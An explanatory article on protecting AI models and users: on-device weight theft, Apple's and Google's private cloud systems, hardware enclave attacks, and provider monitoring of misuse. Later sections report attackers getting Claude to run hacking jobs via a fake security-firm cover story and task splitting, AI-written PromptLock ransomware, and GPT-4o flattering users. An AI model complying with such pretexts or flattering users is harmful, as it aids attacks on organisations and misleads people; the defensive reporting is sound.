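Choosing which layers to protect is difficult because many private models start as a public model that a company adjusts with its own data. An attacker can download the public model, compare it with the exposed layers and use the differences to reconstruct much of what the company tried to hide. Oesch and colleagues recommend choosing the protected parts according to what is secret and what the attacker already knows. The TEESlice system, for example, separates the public and private parts before training and keeps the private ones in protected memory.

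Even then, the chip's electricity use or radio emissions may reveal the weights to someone holding the device. Masking reduces this leak by splitting each sensitive number into random parts, so that no single measurement reveals it. In one set of designs, masking made the product of chip area and computing time 4.7 to 5.4 times as large. A large industrial machine might be able to handle that increase, but a battery-powered sensor probably could not.

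Watermarks help the developer identify a stolen model. The developer trains the model to give an unusual answer to certain secret inputs, then tries those inputs on a suspected copy. A single watermark can show who made the model. To find out which device leaked it, the developer has to give every device a different mark, and the marks have to survive retraining without pointing to an innocent customer. A thief who uses the model privately may never be found out, because the developer cannot test it.

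### Detecting altered models

A device can detect a changed model file by calculating its fingerprint and comparing it with one that the developer has signed. Agyemang and colleagues believe that checking each file when it loads would have caught all their alterations to Apple's models with little overhead. At one gigabyte per second, a 4-gigabyte file takes four seconds to read and check. But an attacker who controls the software that performs the check can make it approve any file, so that software also needs protection.

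A fleet operator can also send each device test inputs with known answers. This might reveal a fault that the developer shipped by mistake, which a signature check would not detect. But a compromised device might detect the tests and answer them correctly while misbehaving on other inputs.

Responding to an alarm can be dangerous. Some chips erase their keys when they detect tampering, so an attacker could disable a heart monitor by setting off its alarm. Oesch and colleagues warn that isolating a healthy device after a false alarm can do as much harm as an attack. An operator can stop sending updates and keys to a compromised device, but cannot recall weights that someone has already copied.

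Research has concentrated on theft. Of the 44 defence papers in the review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, 27 address intellectual property and only three address tampering with the model or its results. The review includes no defences against inputs that fool a model, but this gap is probably smaller than it looks. Many researchers study such inputs without reference to phones, and the review's search required terms such as "mobile AI" or "on-device model".

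### Microsoft's advice for customers' premises

A developer may also install a model on a customer's own server. The customer's administrators control the machine, but the developer may want to keep the weights secret from them. In September 2026, Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* set out how to decide when such a machine should receive weights, keys or data.

The machine has to pass two checks. The first uses attestation, the hardware's signed proof of which software is running, because even a genuine model can run on a compromised machine. The second examines provenance, the record of where the model and its other components came from and who built them, because an approved machine can still load a poisoned model.

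Microsoft treats permission to use the weights as a lease that expires unless the machine keeps passing checks that its software is unchanged. Suppose a factory's lease lasts 24 hours. If someone replaces the server's operating system on Monday afternoon, the server should fail its next check and not receive the key to the weights again. But an attacker who reads the weights from memory before then can keep them. If the factory loses its internet connection, it has to run the check locally or stop using the model when the lease ends. A short lease therefore improves security but makes the service less dependable.

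According to Microsoft's advice, encryption helps protect stored model files from theft, but preventing theft while the model runs requires protected memory everywhere the weights go, including the AI chip. Otherwise, the machine's administrator might read them there. Microsoft also recommends that separate software with fixed rules approve a model's actions, so that a manipulated model can only request them. For example, if an AI system in a warehouse recommended opening a loading door, the separate software would check whether that door may open at that hour.

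A small customer would find this advice hard to follow. A hospital's IT department would have to maintain a list of approved software, check the origin of every model and plan for lost connections. These tasks do take real effort, although Microsoft sells cloud services and security products and so has a commercial interest in making them look difficult.

### Copying a model from its answers

A customer who never sees a model's weights can still copy some of its abilities through distillation, which means sending the model many questions and training another model on its answers.

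Suppose someone distils a model by collecting a million answers of 500 tokens each from a service that charges $10 per million tokens. The answers would cost $5,000, before the cost of the questions and the training. The distilled model would only approximate the original, and is likely to be weakest on subjects the questions didn't cover. Copying a 4-gigabyte file of weights over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes a little over five minutes and produces an exact duplicate.

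A cloud provider can also watch for distillation. It can limit how many questions each customer sends, close suspicious accounts and withhold details such as the probability of each possible word. These measures slow distillation more than they prevent it, because a determined copier can spread the questions over many accounts and make them look ordinary. The developer of an on-device model usually cannot see the questions at all, and the device's owner can query the model continuously. Moving a model to a device therefore makes distillation harder to detect, as well as allowing direct theft.

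An attacker can also use a model's outputs, without its weights, to find ways to fool it. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a study in which researchers recorded the inputs and outputs of ten real apps, trained imitation models on them and looked for inputs that fooled the imitations. About two thirds of the attacks also worked on the original apps. Hiding the weights therefore makes a model harder to fool, but an attacker who can query it enough times still has a good chance of succeeding.

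Locking a model to one device has the same limitation. A copied file may be useless on other hardware, but a thief who keeps the original device can still query the model. Oesch and colleagues therefore want tests of such locks to distinguish between copying the locked file, recovering usable weights and imitating the model from its answers.

### Which losses matter

Google's *Built-in AI Early Preview Program* lets testers use Gemma 4, an open-weight model, through Chrome's built-in AI functions. Stealing Gemma 4 from someone's laptop would be pointless, because Google already gives it away. Altering that copy could still harm an owner who relies on its answers, so even an open-weight model needs protection against tampering.

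Apple's message filter is valuable to Apple, but the company would probably lose little if someone stole the weights. A competitor could train a similar filter, and a fraudster can test messages against the filter on an ordinary phone. Strong protection for the weights might cost more than the loss it prevented.

Losing the weights of a secret frontier model would be far more serious. The thief would avoid the huge cost of training the model and could try to remove its safeguards. The developer could never withdraw the stolen copy. Today's largest models do not fit on phones, so this risk mainly concerns servers on customers' premises. A developer who puts such a model on a customer's server should assume that the customer's administrators, or someone who has hacked their accounts, will have months to look for a way to get at the weights.

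The weights of a model on a military sensor can be valuable even if the model is small and cheap to train. An enemy who captures one sensor may be able to design camouflage that fools every other sensor with the same model. The army could retrain the model and update the remaining sensors, but only if it knew that one was missing and could still reach the others. It may therefore be safer to run the model on a guarded server and have the sensor send its data there, though the sensor would then stop working properly if the enemy jammed the connection.

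### Devices that help with training

In federated learning, a company trains a shared model without collecting its users' data. A phone downloads the current model, trains it on local data, such as what the user has typed, and sends back only the changes to the weights. The company combines changes from many phones and distributes the new model, so every participant receives a copy. But the changes can reveal private data. Sen and Dasgupta describe attacks that reconstruct training images and text from them, and Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite a study in which a dishonest server matched samples of movement data to the right user with up to 92% accuracy. Secure aggregation hides each phone's contribution by adding random numbers that cancel out in the total. If two phones want to report 3 and 5, for example, one can add 7 and the other subtract 7, so the company receives 10 and −2 but still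 gets the sum of 8. However, the company can no longer inspect individual contributions, which makes it harder to notice a participant who sends false changes to corrupt the shared model.

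## Apple's Private Cloud Compute and attacks on protected hardware

Running a model on the phone keeps the user's prompts private, but the phone's memory limits how capable the model can be. In 2024 Apple introduced a compromise called Private Cloud Compute (PCC). An iPhone, iPad or Mac handles the requests its own models can manage and sends harder ones to PCC, a cloud designed so that not even Apple's staff can read them. Google announced a similar system in November 2025.

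Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted data, so a cloud model could use it to answer a request without decrypting it. However, Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security company's assessment of Apple's design, notes that this doesn't yet work at the scale of large language models. Apple therefore lets its servers decrypt each request and tries to make sure they can do nothing except answer it.

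### One request through Apple's system

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets out five requirements. The servers may use personal data only to answer the request, and must keep none of it afterwards. Technical barriers must enforce this, not company policy alone. Apple's engineers must have no special access that bypasses the barriers, even during an outage. An attacker must not be able to target one user without attacking the whole system. Outside researchers must be able to verify all of this.

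When someone asks an iPhone to summarise a long email from a clinic, software on the phone determines whether a local model can do the job. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered this software and found that it does not show the user the result of that decision. It also has no setting that restricts it to local models. In a 2025 version of the Mac software, proofreading, rewriting and image generation ran on the device, while requests to summarise an email or suggest a reply went to the cloud.

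Apple wants only its customers to use PCC, but it doesn't want to know which customer sent which request. It therefore uses blind signatures. The small key from the Microsoft example (*n* = 33, *d* = 7, *e* = 3), which gave 4 the signature 16, shows how they work. To get a signature for 4 without revealing it, the phone picks a random number, say 2, and multiplies 4 by 2³ to get 32. Apple signs 32 by calculating the remainder when 32⁷ is divided by 33, which is also 32, and sends the result back. The phone divides this by 2 and gets 16, a valid signature for 4. Apple has seen neither 4 nor 16, so it cannot recognise the signed token when the phone uses it later. The phone collects a batch of these one-time tokens in advance and attaches one to each request.

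Apple's systems suggest a few PCC servers, called nodes, to the phone. Each node supplies an attestation of the software it runs, and the phone encrypts the request only for nodes whose software appears in a public log. Apple can add to this log but cannot remove an entry without detection. The encrypted request goes first to a relay run by another company, which can see the phone's internet address but cannot read the request. The relay forwards the request to Apple without the address. Someone on the user's Wi-Fi can still see the size and timing of the traffic.

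The node decrypts the email, writes the summary, sends it back and deletes both. Nodes have no remote login for engineers and no general-purpose logging. They generate new random storage keys at every restart, which makes anything left on their disks unreadable.

Encrypting each request for only a few nodes limits the damage if an attacker takes one over. If PCC had 10,000 nodes and each phone encrypted its request for 20 of them, one compromised node could decrypt at most 0.2% of all requests. The attacker could not choose whose requests those were, because the system assigns nodes without identifying the user.

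### What outsiders can check

OpenAI's customers with zero data retention have to trust the company's promise, but Apple helps researchers check its claims about PCC. It publishes the software of every release, some of the source code, and a tool for running a simulated node on a Mac, and it pays people who find flaws. If a court ordered Apple to keep users' requests, as one ordered OpenAI to keep deleted chats, Apple would probably have to write new software and list it in the log before users' devices would send requests to servers running it.

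Researchers might not notice such a change immediately, because Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish a release after logging it. They also get most of the software in compiled form, which is hard to read, and cannot compile the source code themselves to check that it produces the same program. Attestation does not solve this problem, because it proves exactly which program is running but not that the program follows a privacy policy, as *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) points out.

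Dittmar and colleagues found several differences between Apple's description of PCC and the working system. They could use a one-time token between two and five times, and the servers accepted tokens from another device. The servers also did not check the signature on the longer-lived token that shows a device may use PCC, although the published source code includes that check. These faults mainly weaken Apple's control over who uses the service, which matters because Apple cannot look for misuse by reading the requests.

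The team also found a privacy risk: a node could use data attached to the requests it answers to link those that came from the same device. The risk is small because requests go to random nodes, so one dishonest node would receive few from any one person. As Apple had promised, the team found that PCC's answers did not depend on the user's earlier requests.

### Gemini models on Google's machines

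Until 2026 every PCC node used Apple's own chips in Apple's data centres. In June 2026 Apple announced new models developed with Google, using the technology behind Gemini. MacRumors' *Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models* (2026) reports that some run on the device and others on PCC. The most demanding work, such as complex reasoning, goes to Google Cloud.

*Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) reports that the new Siri runs a model with 1.2 trillion weights on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Even at half a byte per weight, that model would need 600 gigabytes of memory, 50 times as much as a phone with 12 gigabytes has.

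The nodes at Google use Intel processors, Nvidia AI chips and Google's Titan security chip. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* observes that users now have to trust more manufacturers and supply chains. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple still approves all the software and keeps a tamper-evident record of every Google machine in the system. For parts that could leak user data, chips from at least two independent manufacturers have to support the attestation. Apple added these protections gradually during a summer preview, so the earliest testers did not have all of them.

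### Google's Private AI Compute

Google's system, Private AI Compute, runs Gemini models on the company's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). It resembles Apple's in most respects. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google's system uses relays run by other companies, anonymous tokens and encrypted memory, and bans engineers from logging in to the TPU machines. The processors beside the TPUs rely on protected hardware from AMD, according to *Google says new cloud-based “Private AI Compute” is just as secure*.

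Google paid NCC Group to examine the system before launch. NCC Group reports that ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the project, including 15 writing the public summary. They reviewed the overall design and selected components but did not fully inspect the software. They found that the timing of messages through the relay could sometimes reveal who had sent a request. Google rated the risk as low because so many people use the system at once that their traffic obscures any one person's.

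At launch, Google's privacy claims rested mainly on this audit. In its technical description, Google called the audit a first step and promised ways for outsiders to check more. An audit describes a system at one point in time, and Google can change the software afterwards. Apple's log covers every later release, but someone still has to examine each one.

### How protected chips work

Apple's nodes at Google and Google's own system both use trusted execution environments. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that these separate the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it and from the customer whose data it processes. The processor encrypts the protected program's memory and blocks other software, including the cloud provider's operating system, from reading it. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect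 a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one. Nvidia's version protects AI chips, but works only alongside a protected processor.

To produce an attestation, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs the fingerprint with a key derived from a secret inside the chip. A certificate from Intel or AMD confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip. The customer's software checks the signature and the fingerprint before it sends any data. An attacker who extracts the signing key can forge attestations that pass these checks.

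### TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted such a key from a fully updated Intel server with an attack they called TEE.fail. The attacker must control the server's operating system and place a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot. Earlier research had put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup built for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron.

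The interposer shows attackers only encrypted data, which they cannot read. But the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always looks the same, and attackers can recognise when it repeats.

That was enough to recover the key. Each signature depends on a secret random number *k*. The signing software first builds a table of prepared values, then goes through *k* a few binary digits at a time and looks up the matching entry. If it takes four digits at a time, the table has 16 entries, and a number of 256 digits needs 64 lookups. The attackers record what each entry looks like in encrypted form, match every lookup to an entry, and so learn *k* four digits at a time. The private key then follows from a single signature:

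private key = (*s* × *k* − *h*) / *r*

Here *r* and *s* are the two parts of the signature, and *h* is the fingerprint of the signed text. The calculation uses remainders, as in the earlier examples.

With this key, the researchers could sign a false attestation for any machine. They also defeated Nvidia's protection by combining a forged Intel attestation with a genuine Nvidia one from a different computer. In one test, they ran a language model chat service with no protection, and it still passed the checks. The operator could have read everything, while users would have thought their prompts were hidden. On AMD's newest server processors, the team extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine.

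Every Intel chip has its own key, so stealing one does not reveal the others. But a customer who receives an attestation cannot tell whether it was signed with a stolen key. Keysight (2025) calls this "Break Once, Run Everywhere".

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the attack extends to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, but says that its protection does not cover physical attacks of this kind. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix for the same reason. Nvidia also excludes physical attacks, according to the Ars Technica article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*. These exclusions were not new, but a customer who bought protection against the cloud provider might reasonably have expected it to work against a provider's technician with physical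 access to the server.

Intel told the researchers that it could not fix the encryption with an update, because the fault is in the hardware. Intel's older PC processors had stronger memory encryption, but could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel used weaker encryption in its server processors so that they could protect up to a terabyte.

### Attacks in 2026

In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues published a successor, *DDRop*. Their interposer is built from $159 of parts, can be installed in minutes and doesn't slow the memory down. It makes the memory ignore a command to write new data, so the old data stays in place. The old data still decrypts correctly, and the processor can't detect that it is out of date.

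On Intel's TDX, the team used this to stop the processor from clearing a table that controls which memory a virtual machine may use. The attacker fills the table beforehand and can then reach memory that should be off limits. In TDX's default mode, the attacker can switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode and copy its contents. Each attempt has a 50% chance of success. A stricter mode prevents this, but in both modes the attacker can give a backdoored virtual machine the fingerprint of a trusted one.

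| Attack | Memory type | Cost of equipment | Protection affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | under €50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | under $1,000 | Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, Nvidia's attestation |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | $159 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

Other attacks published in 2026 need no physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes how someone who controls a server's software can read a virtual machine protected by AMD's SEV-SNP, or forge its attestation. *SKYFALL*, published in November, extracts data from the same kind of virtual machine through traces left in the processor's cache. Physical security does not stop these attacks, and a cloud provider already has the control over software that they require. However, chip makers can often fix such flaws with updates.

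### Which attacks apply to Apple

None of these studies attacked Apple's chips. The four physical attacks work on Intel and AMD servers with removable memory modules. Apple's Mac chips have their memory in the same package, and if the PCC nodes share that design, they have no slot for an interposer. De Meulemeester and colleagues say that owners of ordinary phones and laptops need not worry about DDRop.

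This does not prove that Apple's chips would survive a determined attack. Researchers can buy an Intel server second-hand, but not a PCC node, so fewer people have had the chance to attack one. Apple assumes that a skilled attacker with physical access to a node might extract data from it. The company photographs the parts of every server at high resolution during manufacture, seals the case with a tamper switch, and checks the machine again when it arrives, with an outside observer present.

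The results do matter for PCC on Google Cloud, which uses Intel's TDX. A key stolen from another Intel server should not be enough to impersonate one of these nodes, because Apple requires a second manufacturer's chip for the most sensitive parts and keeps a record of the machines. But those measures would help less if someone fitted an interposer to a genuine node inside Google's building. Google's Private AI Compute depends on AMD's protection, which TEE.fail, DDRop and *Mior* all weaken, although nobody seems to have demonstrated an attack on the service itself.

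### A guarded building or a street cabinet

An attacker needs physical access to a server to use an interposer, so the same Intel chip protects a prompt better in a data centre than at an edge site. Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of access control, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual. By the essay's estimate, the TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes. Few strangers could spend that long alone with a server there, but many could at an edge cabinet beside a mobile mast or in the back room of a shop.

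Suppose an operator has 5,000 edge cabinets, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone opens a given cabinet for long enough to extract its key. The chance that at least one key is stolen that year is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%. If the same number of machines sat in a data centre where guards cut the chance to one in a million per machine, the overall chance would be 0.5%. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the machines' risks are independent. That makes the data centre look safer than it is, since one dishonest technician could reach hundreds of servers. De Meulemeester and colleagues also list tampering during delivery and access forced by a government as ways to get past the guards.

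An ordinary attestation doesn't prove that a machine is in a guarded building. The Ritual engineer writes that anyone can run Google's published firmware on a TDX server in a basement and get an attestation that appears to come from Google Cloud. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden showed that an attacker can silently divert a connection from a genuine protected server to a compromised one. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) lists Meta's system for private AI requests in WhatsApp among those affected.

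*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that the organisation in charge of a machine sign a certificate for the chip's unique number. A customer's software could then reject attestations from any chip that the organisation had not certified. The check adds about five milliseconds. Intel has proposed a similar scheme for its own chips, and AMD has one for cloud providers. But Sakurai assumes that attackers cannot touch the certified machines, which is hard to guarantee for a machine in a street cabinet. If someone steals the key from a certified machine, attestations forged with it will pass until the organisation notices and withdraws the certificate.

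Manufacturers can build edge hardware to resist physical attack. In November 2026 AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal AI Edge chips, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. The chips suit machines such as military sensors, but they cannot replace the server chips that run the largest models.

A hospital that runs a model for its own staff on its own server needs this protection less, because it isn't trying to hide the prompts from whoever holds the machine. The problem arises when users depend on a machine held by a stranger. As the Ritual engineer points out, spreading the work over more operators then makes wrong answers easier to catch but secrets harder to keep. If ten operators run the same calculation, one honest operator can expose a wrong answer, but one dishonest operator can leak any secret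 that all ten hold.

### What stays central

PCC users still depend on Apple for availability. A request needs the relay, Apple's gateway and a working node. If each works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all three work at once 99.7% of the time. The most demanding requests now also need Google Cloud. During an outage, the phone can still use its local models, but they cannot handle the requests it would normally send to PCC.

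Apple also holds the keys that sign the software on every node. Someone who stole them could not read requests straight away, unlike the hackers who forged Microsoft's tokens. They would first have to install their own software on the nodes and add it to the public log, where researchers might notice it. Apple also writes the software that checks the nodes on the user's behalf, and one faulty update to it could weaken the check on hundreds of millions of devices.

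Users have to trust the chip makers too. In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* described how researchers used software alone to extract the root secret of an AMD server processor, from which the chip derives its attestation keys. A manufacturer that keeps copies of such secrets would not need to attack the chip to get them. The Ritual engineer thinks Intel and AMD almost certainly do keep copies, but admits this is speculation. If they do, a government that could compel both the chip maker and the cloud provider could defeat the protection without sending anyone into the data centre.

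## Provider monitoring of misuse compared with locally run models

Apple designed Private Cloud Compute so that its staff cannot read what users ask. Most AI companies can read their users' prompts, and they use this access to look for people who are writing malware, running scams or spying on dissidents. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this monitoring, because the model then runs on machines the developer cannot access.

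### What a central host can do

A company that runs its own model can see which account sent each request. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how one team uses this information. The team finds suspicious activity through automated tools, partners and public sources, then investigates who the user was and what they were doing. It bans the accounts, shares its findings with governments and other companies, and improves the classifiers that flag suspicious requests. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse.

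An improved classifier covers every user as soon as the company installs it. The company can also withdraw a faulty model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, flatter users excessively. It began removing the update three days later, and users didn't have to install anything. But users have no choice when a company removes a model they like, and many complained when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o that August.

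The developer of a downloaded model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch to it. The old copies keep working, so anyone who wants the old behaviour can keep using them.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its tool for programmers, to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

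The attackers built a program that divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave the jobs to several copies of Claude. The attackers claimed to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people had to make perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. In one example, Claude spent between one and four hours finding a flaw and preparing to exploit it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the next step.

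Each job looked legitimate on its own, so a filter that judged one request at a time could easily have missed the attack. Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At its peak the group sent thousands of requests, often several per second, far faster than people could have worked.

Anthropic gives no start date, so it is unclear how long the campaign ran before anyone noticed. The company admits that the attackers' cover story worked for long enough to let them launch the campaign. Anthropic then investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them and warning affected organisations.

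The bans cut off the group's access to Claude through those accounts, but could not remove the group from networks it had already entered. Anthropic found evidence that the group had passed its network access to other teams. It is hard to tell how many of the remaining targets the bans protected, because some attacks would probably have failed anyway. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery.

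### What critics said of the evidence

Many security specialists complained that they could not check Anthropic's account. Reports on hacking groups usually include indicators of compromise, such as web addresses and file fingerprints, that other organisations can look for in their own systems, but Anthropic published none. The Stack quotes one consultant's verdict of "90% Flex 10% Value". It also quotes a well-known researcher, the Grugq, who wondered why Chinese hackers would need an American company's model if China was doing so well in AI.

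Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to scare people so that governments would regulate open models "out of existence". Both sides had a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells access to a closed model and Meta had published the weights of its Llama models.

The lack of indicators made the report much less useful to defenders, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic invented or exaggerated the campaign. Only Anthropic had the logs, so the question is hard to settle. Murray argues in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that even people unimpressed by today's AI hacking would be foolish to assume it will stay unimpressive.

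Anthropic's next threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), addressed part of the criticism. It lists indicators for many of its cases, and outsiders had independently described parts of some. For example, Microsoft had already published an account of how a Russian group stole data from hotel guests through the Wi-Fi.

### Campaigns that went on for weeks

One early success in the September report came in June 2026, when Anthropic banned an account that was building a commercial system to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf. Anthropic found no evidence that the operators had yet used the system's later stages against real people. An AI company can sometimes catch such an operation while its operators are still writing the software, before their victims or a social network could notice anything.

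Other operations lasted much longer. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group stole an AI key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A hacktivist who targeted European political parties worked for a month using only stolen keys and gained access to at least 14 of 42 targets. Requests made with a stolen key appear to come from its owner, so they are harder to recognise as misuse. Cancelling the key also interrupts a legitimate customer's service.

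Banned users can return under other names. The operator of a fake-news business in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts. Anthropic discovered a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic only after a tip from outside researchers. In a case linked to Chinese security offices, Claude complied across many sessions without any safeguard intervening. Nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer were refused, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the developer split the work into smaller pieces.

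These are only the campaigns that Anthropic eventually found, so nobody can calculate what share of misuse it catches. Anthropic also sees only what people do with Claude. An attacker who loses access can move to another company's model, which is one reason AI companies share information about the people they ban.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Central control also lets a company limit access to a new capability before criminals have used it. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics. The companies say the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the American post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

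Anthropic and OpenAI both restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They are also strengthening safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that both companies intend to finish moving their own systems to newer cryptography in the first half of 2027, much sooner than planned.

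Anthropic had been more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a very common cipher. Publishing these attacks put few people at risk because neither affected systems in use at the time, whereas the December weaknesses affect cryptography that people rely on now.

The new safeguards cover only models that the two companies control. In their statement, the companies acknowledge that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research, and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If someone published the weights of a model that could find the same flaws, neither company could add a filter to it. The restrictions therefore mainly give banks, governments and websites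 time to replace the weak methods.

These restrictions also hinder honest researchers. People come to trust a cipher because many experts have tried and failed to break it, as the companies point out in their own statement. A commercial model may now refuse to help a university cryptographer test a widely used cipher.

### PromptLock

In August 2025 the Slovak security company ESET announced the first known AI-powered ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. According to iTnews' *ESET spots "PromptLock" AI-powered ransomware*, PromptLock used Ollama to send prompts to gpt-oss:20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The model then wrote the malicious scripts during the attack.

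PromptLock turned out to be academic work, according to Splunk's *PromptLock PoC Ransomware*. In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) describe the prototype, which they built at New York University. The program contains prompts in ordinary language instead of finished malicious code. A model uses them to explore the victim's machine, write suitable code and compose a personalised ransom demand without a human operator. The code varies from one machine to the next, which makes it harder for antivirus software to recognise.

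OpenAI had trained the model but could not see these prompts and had no account to close. If the program had used OpenAI's cloud service, every infected machine would have sent similar prompts to the company. OpenAI could have recognised the pattern and cancelled the access key, which would have stopped every copy that relied on it.

ESET saw several signs that PromptLock was unfinished or only a demonstration. SecurityWeek thought typical networks were unlikely to meet its requirements, including its need for Ollama. A real attacker could avoid that problem by running the model on their own server, or perhaps on one of the thousands of Ollama servers that strangers can use without a password. The infected machine would then have to contact that server, and the victim's security team might notice the traffic.

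Defenders can detect an attack without an AI company's help. The antivirus company ESET found PromptLock by examining the malware itself. Raz and colleagues also published signs that defenders can look for in a machine's behaviour. A program that suddenly encrypts thousands of files is suspicious whether a person or a model wrote it. But this kind of detection has to work on each potential victim's machine, whereas an AI company might be able to protect them all by stopping the attacker.

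According to Anthropic's September report, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. The platform can produce a file on any phone number without requiring a court order, although Malian law requires one for some records. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which stopped further engineering help from Claude. The ban did not affect the surveillance because the finished platform runs local models on the customer's own machines.

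### Cloud providers as a checkpoint

AI companies cannot monitor open-weight models running on other people's machines, so some policymakers want the cloud providers that rent out machines to help. A provider would check the identity of customers who rent large amounts of AI hardware, much as a bank checks its customers to prevent money laundering. It would also keep records, refuse suspicious customers and report certain activities to the government. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule of this kind for foreign customers. The rule would also have required American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

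Monitoring through cloud providers is practical because five companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity, and a government can supervise them much more easily than millions of people who download models. A provider also knows who pays for its chips and how many they use, even when it cannot read their prompts. It could therefore notice an unknown company that suddenly rents thousands of chips to run or modify an open-weight model.

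Identity checks on large customers are more useful for controlling training than for stopping misuse, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. If the law required checks only on customers who rented more than 1,000 chips, it would miss an attacker who needed eight to run a large open-weight model. Lowering the limit to eight would bring in universities, small companies and hobbyists, and the provider would have to tell a few criminals from a very large number of ordinary customers.

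Some capable models do not need rented hardware. The model that PromptLock used has about 20 billion weights. At half a byte each, they take up 10 gigabytes, which fits on a good laptop. The much larger model behind Apple's new Siri would need about 600 gigabytes at the same precision. If developers halved the memory needed for a given level of ability every year, a computer with 64 gigabytes could run an equally capable model in a little over three years, and a phone with 12 gigabytes could in less than six. That rate is an assumption, but any steady improvement will eventually let people run models with today's capabilities on their own devices, where providers cannot monitor misuse.

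Large attacks would still be difficult to run at home. An attack that made two requests per second, each with a 300-token answer, would have to generate 600 tokens per second. If a laptop generated 30 tokens per second, the attacker would need 20 laptops. A group that wanted to attack 30 organisations at once might therefore rent chips in a data centre, though a patient group could attack them one at a time on its own machine.

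Criminals can also get around identity checks. One group in Anthropic's September report sent people to fake verification pages, had them complete a genuine identity check, and then took over the verified session. Users in Iran, where Anthropic does not offer Claude, registered with foreign phone numbers and hid their location. Identity checks make large-scale misuse more expensive and give investigators a lead, but the name on an account may belong to a victim.

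Requiring customers to identify themselves before large training runs therefore looks worthwhile for the next few years, since it would affect few people and no one would have to read their data. The case for extending this check to everyone who rents a few chips is much weaker, because those customers could increasingly buy a suitable computer instead, and those with something to hide would be the most likely to do so.

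### Surveillance and power

Monitoring for misuse is a form of surveillance, even when its purpose is good. According to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, Anthropic's September report includes pieces of users' prompts and code. Those users had broken the rules, but finding them requires someone to look at many innocent people's chats. In a hypothetical service with 100 million users, 1,000 are planning attacks. A classifier that flags 90% of the attackers and only 1 in 10,000 of the others would flag 900 attackers and about 10,000 innocent people. If employees then read the flagged chats, about 11 in 12 of the people whose chats they read would be innocent.

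The company also has to keep chats long enough to find patterns of misuse that take days to appear. A court can demand those records, as one did from OpenAI in 2025, and hackers can steal them.

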